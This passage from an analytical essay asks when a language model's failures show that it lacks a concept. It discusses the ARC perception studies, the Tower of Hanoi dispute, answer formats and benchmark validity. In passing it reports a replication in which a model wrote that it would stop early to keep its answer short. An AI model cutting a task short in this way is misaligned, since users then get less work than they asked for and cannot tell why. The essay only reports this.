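This is doubtful, because Wang and colleagues told the describing model to attend to features that people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. In one ARC puzzle, a small block in the bottom right corner contains a yellow pixel, whose position determines how far a green shape in the upper left rotates. One could also describe this grid as 25 separate cells, as five rows or as a count of each colour. A solver who reads about a green shape and a block with one yellow pixel no longer has to consider these alternatives, and ruling them out is arguably part of finding the rule. Wang and colleagues count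 this step as perception because people do it at a glance.

The descriptions also give the model more text, which can help even if it adds nothing about the picture. An evaluator could separate these effects on Mini-ARC by replacing the descriptions with an exact list of every cell's colour, which would give the model the grid's contents without picking out any objects. If the list helped as much as the descriptions did, the case for a perception problem would be much stronger.

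Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning for 50 or 100 tasks from each set, and attributed about 80 percent of the failures to perception. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. A model that misread a grid, and would have missed the rule anyway, therefore counts only as having misread the grid. We can see how much this matters by comparing their counts with and without descriptions:

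| Puzzles | Input | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | Images only | 39 | 5 | 6 |
| Mini-ARC | With descriptions | 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | Images only | 32 | 6 | 62 |
| Bongard-LOGO | With descriptions | 13 | 14 | 73 |
| ACRE | Images only | 32 | 6 | 12 |
| ACRE | With descriptions | 25 | 7 | 18 |

Descriptions reduced perception errors by 41 in total, but the models solved only 24 more tasks and made 17 more reasoning errors. On Mini-ARC, GPT-4o solved only 13 of the 26 puzzles in which the researchers found no perception error. Perception was usually the first obstacle, but better perception would have fixed far fewer than 80 percent of the failures.

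### Clinical vision tests for models

In late 2024, researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 vision tests, 29 from batteries that clinicians use with patients and 22 from experimental psychology. They counted a score more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults as a clinically significant deficit. GPT-4o and Claude each had 18 such deficits, and Gemini had 16.

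The models recognized ordinary objects about as well as people or better, but they did badly at comparing line lengths and circle sizes, and when shapes overlapped or hid one another. People with apperceptive agnosia, who can't put together the shapes they see, usually can't recognize objects by sight either. The models apparently recognized objects without needing to judge simple shapes well.

The number of deficits depends partly on how easy the tests are for people. If nearly all healthy adults get full marks, the standard deviation is tiny, and two or three mistakes can put a model below the threshold. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because the three models had very similar strengths and weaknesses.

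These results don't show that the models lacked the concept of one line being longer than another. An evaluator could test for the concept by giving them the lengths as numbers. Other research on open models suggested that the image-processing part captured such relations well enough, but the text-producing part made little use of them without further training, which would be a use failure. Companies have since replaced all three models, so the number of deficits is now mainly of historical interest.

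### What current models still misread

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 544 questions that most people can answer easily. In one question, the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt.

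Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the questions come in 136 families of four similar ones. When models had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and all the questions in a family, the top five averaged 85.8 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4 percent.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers. This figure is a share of the errors, not the rate at which models get visual questions wrong, and it depends on how many visual questions the exam contains. It also depends on how the questions were selected. Kelly and colleagues tried each candidate question four times on five models and kept it only if at least one model made a mistake, so the exam contains an unusually high proportion of whatever those models tend to get wrong. The exam is good for finding remaining weaknesses,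 but it doesn't measure how often models misread pictures in ordinary use.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) tested current models on 2,876 visual questions that its developers had made sure ordinary people could reliably answer. The models showed consistent weaknesses.

Humanity's First Exam found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. In letter tasks, models could often correct their errors by writing out the spelling, because they had learned it in training. But if a model's image processing has lost a detail, such as the steam above a mug, writing more can't recover it. The result is therefore consistent with an interface limit, though the model may instead have the visual information but be unable to work with it easily in words.

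A missing concept is less likely to explain the best models' failures. When one success in four attempts counted as a pass, the top five scored 100 percent, even at the level of whole families. Some successes may have been lucky, since a question about a small number of mugs has few plausible answers, but luck is unlikely to explain a perfect score across the exam.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

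The answer format can also hide an ability. Hu and Frank made four comparisons using 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the grammar test, a model either answered a question about two sentences or assigned them probabilities. Another test used short passages whose last word depends on the whole text. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct word, either directly after the passage or after a question about which word was most likely to come next.

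The other two comparisons were between producing an answer and choosing one. One used puzzles about patterns of digits, and the other used trick questions. For example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Many people say the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50. In the production test, the model had to write the answer. In the forced-choice test, Hu and Frank checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the correct answer than to the tempting one.

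A model can pass the second test but fail the first. Suppose it gives the correct answer, "$1.50", a probability of 5 percent, the tempting answer, "$3", 2 percent, and some irrelevant reply 30 percent. It ranks the correct answer above the tempting one but will usually write something else.

The gap between easy and hard formats was smaller in larger models, and this trend was statistically significant in every comparison except the trick questions, where larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers. The researchers also gave one model, OLMo 7B, the digit puzzles and word predictions at ten points in its training. Its abilities showed earlier in the easier formats.

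Hu and Frank suggest that larger models are better at handling the additional demands, such as interpreting a question or remembering an intermediate result while reading more text. Producing an answer also requires more accurate probabilities than choosing between two options, and we would expect that accuracy to improve with training. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them directly.

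Guessing could also explain part of the result. A model that knows nothing about a trick question will still choose the correct option about half the time, but will almost never write the correct answer. Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of correct answers. The log odds are 0 at 50 percent and about −4.6 at 1 percent. A model without the ability would therefore show a gap of about 4.6, which would shrink as it learned to solve the problems.

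The two language comparisons don't have this problem, because both grammar tests have two options and both prediction tests measure the probability of the same word. This makes these comparisons better evidence that a question can hide knowledge. The Pythia and OLMo models did no better than guessing when asked which sentence was more grammatical, so someone who had only asked them would have concluded that they couldn't tell the difference. When Hu and Frank compared the probabilities of the sentences instead, the models generally did better.

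### Later tests of answer format

Hu and Frank's method needs the probabilities of individual tokens, so they couldn't apply it to closed models. We also learn little from it about chat models, which are trained to answer questions. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) instead had 24 open and closed models write, check and repair logical proofs in a simple notation.

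An ordinary proof checker rejects a sound argument over a small slip in notation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a checker that tolerates minor slips and looks for the first real error. They found that leading models often had a good strategy for a proof but made mistakes carrying it out, a pattern that a strict pass-or-fail score would have hidden.

They also found that models often wrote an invalid step in a proof but rejected the same step when given it alone. This is hard to explain as an inability to tell which steps are valid. It looks like a use failure, as long as the model also accepts valid steps, because a model that rejected every step would reject its own mistakes too.

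### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about working space began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which a team at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that it could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well up to a certain number of disks, after which their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near this point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The team concluded that the models had fundamental limitations in reasoning.

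Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were at fault, partly because the answers they required were too long. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimated about ten tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the final list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
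| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two of the models in the study, could write at most 64,000 tokens. By this estimate, they couldn't have listed the moves for 13 disks however well they reasoned. Shojaee and colleagues later removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models had already begun to fail at seven or eight disks, where the list takes up only a small part of the 64,000 tokens.

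Lawsen concedes that the failures began well before the limit, but suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers from getting too long. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop for this reason. This can't explain the errors that Shojaee and colleagues describe in their response to critics. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and cutting an answer short would leave the list of moves unfinished rather than introduce an illegal move.

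Lawsen's second objection was clearly right. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles and scored models as failing them. They have since limited their analysis to five pairs or fewer, but most models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

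Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models had evidently learned the method in some form. But the puzzle is famous, and they may have reproduced a program from their training data. Writing the program also doesn't show that a model can carry out the steps without running code, which is what the original test required.

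Shojaee and colleagues drew too strong a conclusion from an experiment in which they gave the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and saw no improvement. We wouldn't expect an explanation to help a model that already knows how to solve the puzzle. They repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to change places. The algorithm they supplied for that puzzle was a general trial-and-error search, so the models still had to find the solution themselves.

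### Shorter answers and solvable puzzles

Two later studies tested whether models would succeed if they had less to write or keep track of. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed at around eight disks. Each answer was short, so an output limit can't explain these failures. Two copies of the model that took turns did even worse, often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

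When the River Crossing puzzles were solvable, the same model succeeded even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This task has a simple solution, although Dellibarda Varela and colleagues regard it as highly complex. Two pairs cross, one pair returns, and they repeat this until everyone is across. Every actor is always with their own agent, so no crossing breaks the rules. The solution takes 197 crossings but almost no planning, so the model's success shows that long answers were not a problem in themselves. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, which requires a much shorter but carefully planned solution.

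In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), an outside program told the models which moves were allowed in a board puzzle. This spared them some of the work of tracking the board, but none of them solved a puzzle. Most failures were loops, in which a model returned to a position it had already visited. In 68 percent of cases, GPT-5-mini instead kept making valid moves until it reached the 50-move limit.

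The paper interprets this as a failure of planning, which it may well be. But the program reminded the models only of their previous move, and a model without a record of earlier positions would struggle to notice that it was going in circles. Adding such a record would show whether the problem was planning or memory.

### Can small errors look like a collapse?

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that small errors building up over a long task can make a model fail suddenly on longer puzzles. Such a failure therefore may not show that the model has reached the limit of what it can understand. Some of the errors would cancel out if they were independent across steps, but if they tend to point in the same direction, their total grows in proportion to the length of the task, and the model gives a wrong answer once the total crosses a threshold.

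Their formula for accuracy is

*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2),

where *c* is the length of the task, *r* is a noise rate, and *q* is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the correct one. Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to

*a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

As an illustration, suppose that a model solves the Tower of Hanoi with five disks 99 percent of the time. We can compare this formula with the simpler assumption that every move has the same independent chance of error:

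| Disks | Moves | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 99% | 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 98% | 67% |
| 7 | 127 | 96% | 24% |
| 8 | 255 | 92% | 7% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy falls from nearly perfect to nearly zero as three disks are added, even though the model's understanding doesn't change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a similar pattern. It was almost perfectly accurate with five disks and failed with about eight or more.

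Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight kinds of task, using about 200,000 prompts and three models. It fit the results well in many cases but failed completely in one. A good fit doesn't prove that errors accumulate as they describe, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many curves that start high and fall. They also found that a version with uncorrelated errors fit about as well. Still, their work shows that a sudden collapse doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks a concept.

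### Making every move separately

If errors accumulate over a long text, a model should do much better when it makes each move in a new conversation. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this by giving models the best strategy for a puzzle and the current position, and asking for a single move. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8 percent on any move. When errors are this rare, asking several times and taking the most common answer can remove most of them. Other researchers have used a similar method to solve very long versions of the puzzle.

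Checker Jumping gave a different result. The models made most moves almost perfectly, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time. Asking repeatedly didn't help with these moves, because the most common answer was wrong. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle by this method. With 16, which takes more moves, it succeeded 96 percent of the time. Neither solution length nor accumulated errors can explain this, since every move started from a fresh prompt.

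The difficult moves also differed between models, so they probably weren't the hardest parts of the puzzle in general. Pushkin and Abbé found that the models often got these moves right when they had to write the next eight moves instead of one. A method that combined several of these longer predictions raised GPT-5.2's success rate with 15 checkers from 0 to 100 percent.

GPT-5.2 could therefore make the moves it had consistently got wrong. This was a use failure caused by how the researchers had divided the task, which gave the model too little context rather than too much to write. Pushkin and Abbé ran GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, so allowing more reasoning before each single move might have had the same effect.

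## When does a failure show that a concept is missing?

If Pushkin and Abbé had stopped testing GPT-5.2 earlier, they could have concluded that it couldn't find certain moves in Checker Jumping. But evaluators can't keep changing a test forever, so they need a way to decide when a failure is good evidence that a concept is missing.

### Failures with another cause

Millière and Rathkopf use the term auxiliary oversight for overlooking the possibility that a failure had a cause other than a lack of ability. The causes they describe include auxiliary task demands, too little computation, and mechanistic interference, in which one process inside a model disrupts another that would have produced the right answer. Their example of interference is a small network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues found that such a network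 can develop a general method for these sums and still do badly on new ones for a while, because answers it memorized in training interfere with that method.

One could object that an ability with so little influence on the answers is merely fragile. Millière and Rathkopf reply that the general method exists and that researchers can isolate it from the process that interferes with it. Their reply is convincing only when someone has isolated the method. Datta and colleagues, for example, suspected interference in letter counting but did not do this.

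Evaluators also need a rule for deciding which demands to excuse. For Millière and Rathkopf, a demand is genuine if it lowers performance, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Hu and Frank's question about which of two sentences is better English meets both conditions, because a model can follow grammar without being able to comment on it. Experiments can show whether a demand lowers performance, but whether it is independent of the ability depends on how we define the ability, and people can disagree about that regardless of the scores.

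An interface limit may explain one model's failure but not another's. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared probability tests with direct questions in Google's Gemma 3 models. In the languages with the most resources, the accuracy gap between the two methods was 0.473 for the base model with 1 billion parameters but only 0.070 for the one with 27 billion.

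### Infants, a chimpanzee and image networks

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) recommends adapting a test to the limits of whoever takes it, as developmental psychologists do. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall, but they may only have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore showed infants objects that rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, apparently because they had expected those objects to fall.

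The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts may be the only obstacle. Researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more plausible that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

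Firestone applies this reasoning to networks that classify images. These networks had to choose from a fixed set of labels, and some confidently label a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar choice, people agreed with the networks more often than they would by chance, even though the mistake looks very inhuman.

Nine networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they were little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one problem of this kind, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned almost nothing from a million. The images were simple, and people and networks had the same two possible answers, so Firestone considers this a real difference between them.

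Kim and colleagues, who ran that experiment, attributed the failure to a fundamental weakness of feedforward networks, which pass information in one direction only. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) later reported that visual reasoning tasks may not require feedback. The nine networks did fail, but Kim and colleagues went too far in drawing a conclusion about feedforward networks in general.

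### Making hidden competence testable

If a model's defenders can blame every failure on some bottleneck, the claim that the model has the concept but can't show it becomes empty, because no result can count against it.

To avoid this, the defenders should have to name the bottleneck before the test. Removing it should then restore performance without supplying the answer.

Naming the bottleneck in advance guards against selective reporting. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 changes that have no real effect, and each has a 5 percent chance of showing a statistically significant improvement anyway. The chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. In the dispute over letter puzzles, Webb and colleagues proposed counting as the bottleneck only after the models had done badly with a shuffled alphabet. They may be right, but their explanation needs to be tested on new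 puzzles.

It can be hard to tell whether a change to a question supplies the answer. Typing "seventeen" with spaces gives the model the letters but leaves it to count them. Numbering each e as well would give it the answer. Describing an ARC grid as a green shape and a yellow pixel is somewhere in between. One check is to give the altered question to a system that certainly lacks the concept, such as a program that repeats the last number in the text. If the program now passes, the altered question no longer tests for the concept.

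Regrouping digits from the right meets the condition well, because Singh and Strouse had already identified digit grouping as a problem and Llama still had to do the addition or subtraction itself. The change removed about half of Llama's errors, so the claim of hidden competence is justified for that half. The other errors need a different explanation.

If removing a bottleneck doesn't help, the case for a missing concept gets stronger. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the concept is missing, a 20 percent chance that the problem is the input, 15 percent that it is the answer format, 10 percent that it is working space, and 5 percent that it is something nobody has thought of. Suppose also that removing the right bottleneck would always reveal the concept.

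| Bottlenecks removed without improvement | Chance that the concept is missing |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Input | 50 / 80 = 62.5% |
| Input and answer format | 50 / 65 = 77% |
| Input, answer format and working space | 50 / 55 = 91% |

The probability that the concept is missing never reaches 100 percent, because an unknown bottleneck is always possible. But after the third test, the chance of hidden competence is only 9 percent. This calculation assumes a single bottleneck. When there may be several, the evaluator should finish by removing all of them together.

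Millière and Rathkopf hope that looking inside models will help settle such cases. This works better for showing that a concept is present than for showing that it is absent. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) looks for weak spots by breaking a model's internal activity into features that correspond to concepts. The paper acknowledges that this method can't detect a concept the model lacks entirely, because no feature corresponds to it. Even when a feature is active, the model may not be able to use the concept.

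### Is spelling part of knowing a word?

People who never learned to read can know thousands of words without being able to spell them. Spelling is therefore not part of knowing what a word means or how to use it. Miscounting the e's in "seventeen" is no evidence that a model doesn't know the word.

When a model miscounts the letters in a word, the error may be evidence that it can't spell the word. Tokenization could explain why it never learned the spelling, but the model would still lack that knowledge. Whether an evaluator may excuse the error depends on whether the test is meant to measure counting, vocabulary or spelling.

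Someone who knows English only by ear can't say how many e's are in "seventeen", but they can count its three syllables. If a friend reads out the letters, they can also count how often they hear "e". The friend has supplied the spelling but not the number, so this person already had the concept of counting and lacked only that information.

A person who can't spell will usually say so, but the chatbot in Husk's video answered "three" and stuck to it. Missing information can explain why a system can't determine the number, but not why it gives one anyway. Failing to detect that information is missing is a different problem, and separating the letters in the prompt doesn't fix it.

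### Succeeding only with a tool

Models often write a correct algorithm and then make mistakes when they carry it out themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this the knowing-doing gap and notes that the errors tend to appear when a variable's value has to change. Models can avoid these errors by having an external program run the algorithm.

A correct answer obtained with a tool is stronger evidence that the model has the concept when the tool does less of the work. A model that writes a loop that goes through a word and adds one to a tally at every "e" has described how to count. Calling a ready-made counting function only requires the model to recognize that the question is about counting. If it looked the answer up on a web page, we would learn nothing about its grasp of numbers.

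Logic problems raise the same issue. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) describes a method in which a model translates a problem into formal logic and an automated reasoner solves it. A correct solution is evidence that the model understood the problem well enough to translate it, but not that the model can make the deductions, because the reasoner made them.

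An evaluator can find out more by taking the tool away and making the problem very small, such as counting three words in a list. The evaluator can also give the model a faulty tool. If the tool reports twelve e's in "seventeen", a model that understands counting should be able to notice that a nine-letter word can't contain twelve e's.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Some failures are harder to attribute to an interface limit. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when completing one, and then recognized that its words didn't rhyme.

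Short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways and tend to do so consistently. Someone who thinks that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly, so one good question can expose the mistake.

An interpretation of a concept labels every possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone *S* is a smallest set of questions that a person can get entirely right only if their interpretation is *f*\*. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* but not everywhere else. Exams designed for people are therefore valid for models if models misunderstand concepts only in ways that people do.

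Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The table shows the models' average error rates on concepts they had defined correctly.

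| Field | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Mancoridis and colleagues double the classification error rate, so that random guessing scores 1 instead of 0.5. Their headline figure of 0.55 for classification therefore means about 27 percent of the answers were wrong. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticizes this scaling as confusing, but mistakenly halves the writing and editing rates too, which were not doubled.

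The tasks also make extra demands that could cause a model to fail even if it understands the concept. Haiku and slant rhyme depend on sounds, but a text model receives no audio. Some writing tasks required a word beginning with M, and some game theory tasks required a payoff table with no repeated numbers.

Classification in game theory has the fewest such problems, and the models still got 21 percent of it wrong. A lack of working space seems to explain part of this. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with 23.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. The difference is about two and a half standard errors. But R1 did no better than V3 on psychological biases and worse at editing, so more reasoning does not reduce errors on every task.

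The main weakness is that nobody measured how well people do. The LessWrong post points out that students also memorize definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues checked a related concern by requiring several correct classifications in addition to the definition, but this improved later performance only modestly. Rote definitions are therefore a less likely explanation for the models' errors, but we still don't know how many errors people would make. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against anthropofabulation, or judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

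For psychological biases, a rough human baseline should be easy to get. Three psychologists judged each Reddit post in the classification test, and the majority judgment counted as the correct answer. The share of individual judgments that differed from the majority would show how hard the task is for experts.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce examples and non-examples of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation to say which was which. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o's contradictions are hard to explain as a consistent but unusual understanding of the concepts. But consistent answers can still be wrong. Gemini 2.0 contradicted itself in only 8 percent of game theory cases, yet it got every game theory example wrong in the writing task.

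Few of these results meet the definition of a missing concept. The models classified most examples correctly, and GPT-4o could identify its own words as not rhyming. A failure to use the concepts, or a partial grasp of them, fits the results better.

### Failures in plain text with short answers

In an example from *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 compared 9.9 with 9.11. It noted that 90 is greater than 11 but then concluded that 9.11 was larger. It also calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21 instead of −0.79. The model made the right comparison and drew the wrong conclusion from it, so its input can't have been the only problem. The paper attributes such errors to separate internal pathways for explaining and doing, but a wrong answer alone can't show that.

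In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), six models answered 1,360 questions about cause and effect. Only 42 questions had wrong answers from four or more models, and six had wrong answers from all of them. Two of these six concerned regression to the mean, the tendency for extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. In each, a character correctly raised this as a possible explanation for an improvement. All the models answered "yes", but the expected answer was "no", because without a control group nobody could know that regression was the actual explanation.

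Tokenization and lack of space are unlikely causes here. But the models may have been answering whether the character's reasoning was sensible. An evaluator could ask separately whether regression to the mean was possible and whether the evidence established it. If a model still answered "yes" to both, it would be confusing a possible cause with a proven one.

Reasoning can make a model overlook a mistake. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would reject altered definitions. One said that a standby element takes over when a failure occurs, but omitted that the failure must be in the primary element. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted an altered definition that at least one other model rejected. The paper suggests that they filled in the missing words from their own knowledge. In some cases, a model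 identified a possible problem while reasoning but accepted the definition anyway.

These look like use failures, since the models had the knowledge they needed to spot the error. But the researchers chose the 78 cases because the reasoning models did badly on them, so they don't show that reasoning usually hurts. A helpful human reader might also fill in the missing words. Telling the models to judge only the literal definition would show whether they had read it too charitably.

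*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a large gap between a model's internal information and its answers. Physicians wrote patient cases, some of which contained a hazard. A probe of Qwen 2.5 7B separated the hazardous cases from the others with a score of 98.2 percent, but the model's answers detected only 45.1 percent of the hazards.

The paper subtracts one score from the other to get a gap of 53 points between the probe and the model, but the two scores measure different things. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. The model's score is the share of hazards it reported, which would rise if it flagged cases more readily. The paper also found that methods for intervening inside the model couldn't correct its errors. Nobody has shown that removing a bottleneck restores performance, so the condition for hidden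 competence isn't met.

### Following the rules of an invented language

Models can also succeed where familiar patterns should mislead them. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tests the common description of models as stochastic parrots, which only reproduce superficial patterns of words and symbols. The researchers described invented languages to five models without giving any examples of correct output. They left out counting because people don't need it to know a language.

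One test used letter pairs that are rare in English. The models wrote an ordinary story, an ordinary story after seeing a list of the rare pairs, or a story in a new language built from those pairs. If models only repeated what was in the prompt, the list should have had a similar effect on the last two kinds of story. The table shows the median share of rare pairs in the stories after the researchers cleaned the outputs.

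| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, pairs listed | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The models' results differed clearly between seeing the pairs and having to use them, except for Llama's, which showed no reliable difference. Llama was a base model, so its failure is weak evidence that it couldn't understand the instructions.

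This test shows that the models understood what the instruction asked, but a model could do well by stringing rare pairs together without creating anything like a language. The translation tasks are more demanding because they have exact answers. On one task, all five models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, which is a low standard. Some models also produced exact matches, even on a harder task whose answers shared no characters with the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text and found no sign that the models had seen the tasks before.

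They describe their results as an existence proof and don't claim that the models understand language as people do. This is reasonable, because a few exact translations are enough to show that a model can apply unfamiliar rules, even if it often fails to.

### Older failures and newer models

Developers have since replaced all seven models in the main potemkin test. Self-contradiction was already rare in some of the reasoning models of early 2025, so GPT-4o's high rate is weak evidence about current systems. We can't assume that current models have also stopped misapplying definitions, because DeepSeek-R1 still made many mistakes even though it hardly ever contradicted itself.

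Newer models' results are also hard to reconcile with the broad conclusion of *The Illusion of Thinking*, that reasoning models have a fundamental inability to reason. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts that paper with later results. Reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in a single attempt. But proving a theorem doesn't require a model to write out 255 disk moves without an error, so the narrower finding about long lists of moves needs a separate retest.

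### Success without the concept

Evaluators should be as suspicious of success as of failure. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that answers addition problems from a giant table of memorized sums. It would answer every sum in the table correctly but wouldn't be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle sums outside it.

Testing a model on longer numbers can rule out the possibility that it has memorized every answer. A large model could easily memorize the sums of all 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to store. A model that reliably adds random ten-digit numbers must have some general method. It may still have memorized smaller sums, as people do when they learn to add single digits, and combine them with a rule for carrying.

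The condition for excusing failures works in reverse for successes. A critic who suspects a shortcut should name it and block it without making the task harder in other ways. To check whether a model guesses letter counts from word length, an evaluator can use long words in which the letter occurs only once. A model that always answers "1" would do well on these words, so the test also needs short words with several occurrences.

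Critics go too far when they dismiss a method only because it differs from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism. A model that adds in an unusual way is still competent at addition if its method works in general.

*TempoBench* (2025) shows how hard it can be to tell a workaround from a legitimate method. Leading models got 75 to 96 percent of the steps right when they simulated how a system behaved, but had more trouble identifying which conditions caused an outcome. Without extended reasoning, two models found about 94 percent of the relevant conditions, but roughly half of those they named were irrelevant. With more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning, models began to test what would have happened if a condition had been different. The two reasoning models solved 69.8 and 79.2 percent of the easiest causal tasks.

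Checking whether an outcome changes without a certain condition is a standard way to find its cause, so a model that does this deliberately seems to have at least part of the concept. The paper describes the method as brute force that only imitates real causal reasoning, but the better objection is that it may not work on larger problems. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million. If a model relies on trying combinations, its accuracy should fall sharply as researchers add irrelevant conditions, even when the cause stays equally simple.

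## Which evaluation designs would support a claim about understanding?

A model may do well on a test of causal reasoning because it understands causes or because it uses a search that works only on small problems. How well its score supports a claim about understanding depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which the test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed this idea because they can't observe abilities directly and must infer them from people's answers. Evaluators of language models have the same problem, and models can also fail in ways that no person would.

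### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the designers of language model tests deal with construct validity. They searched 46,114 articles published up to 2024 from six leading conferences. Then 29 experts read the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

| What the article did | Share of articles |
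|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence for the benchmark's construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Required a structured answer format, such as JSON | 21.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, so two benchmarks of "reasoning" may measure different things. The percentages are approximate because most articles had only one main reviewer. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

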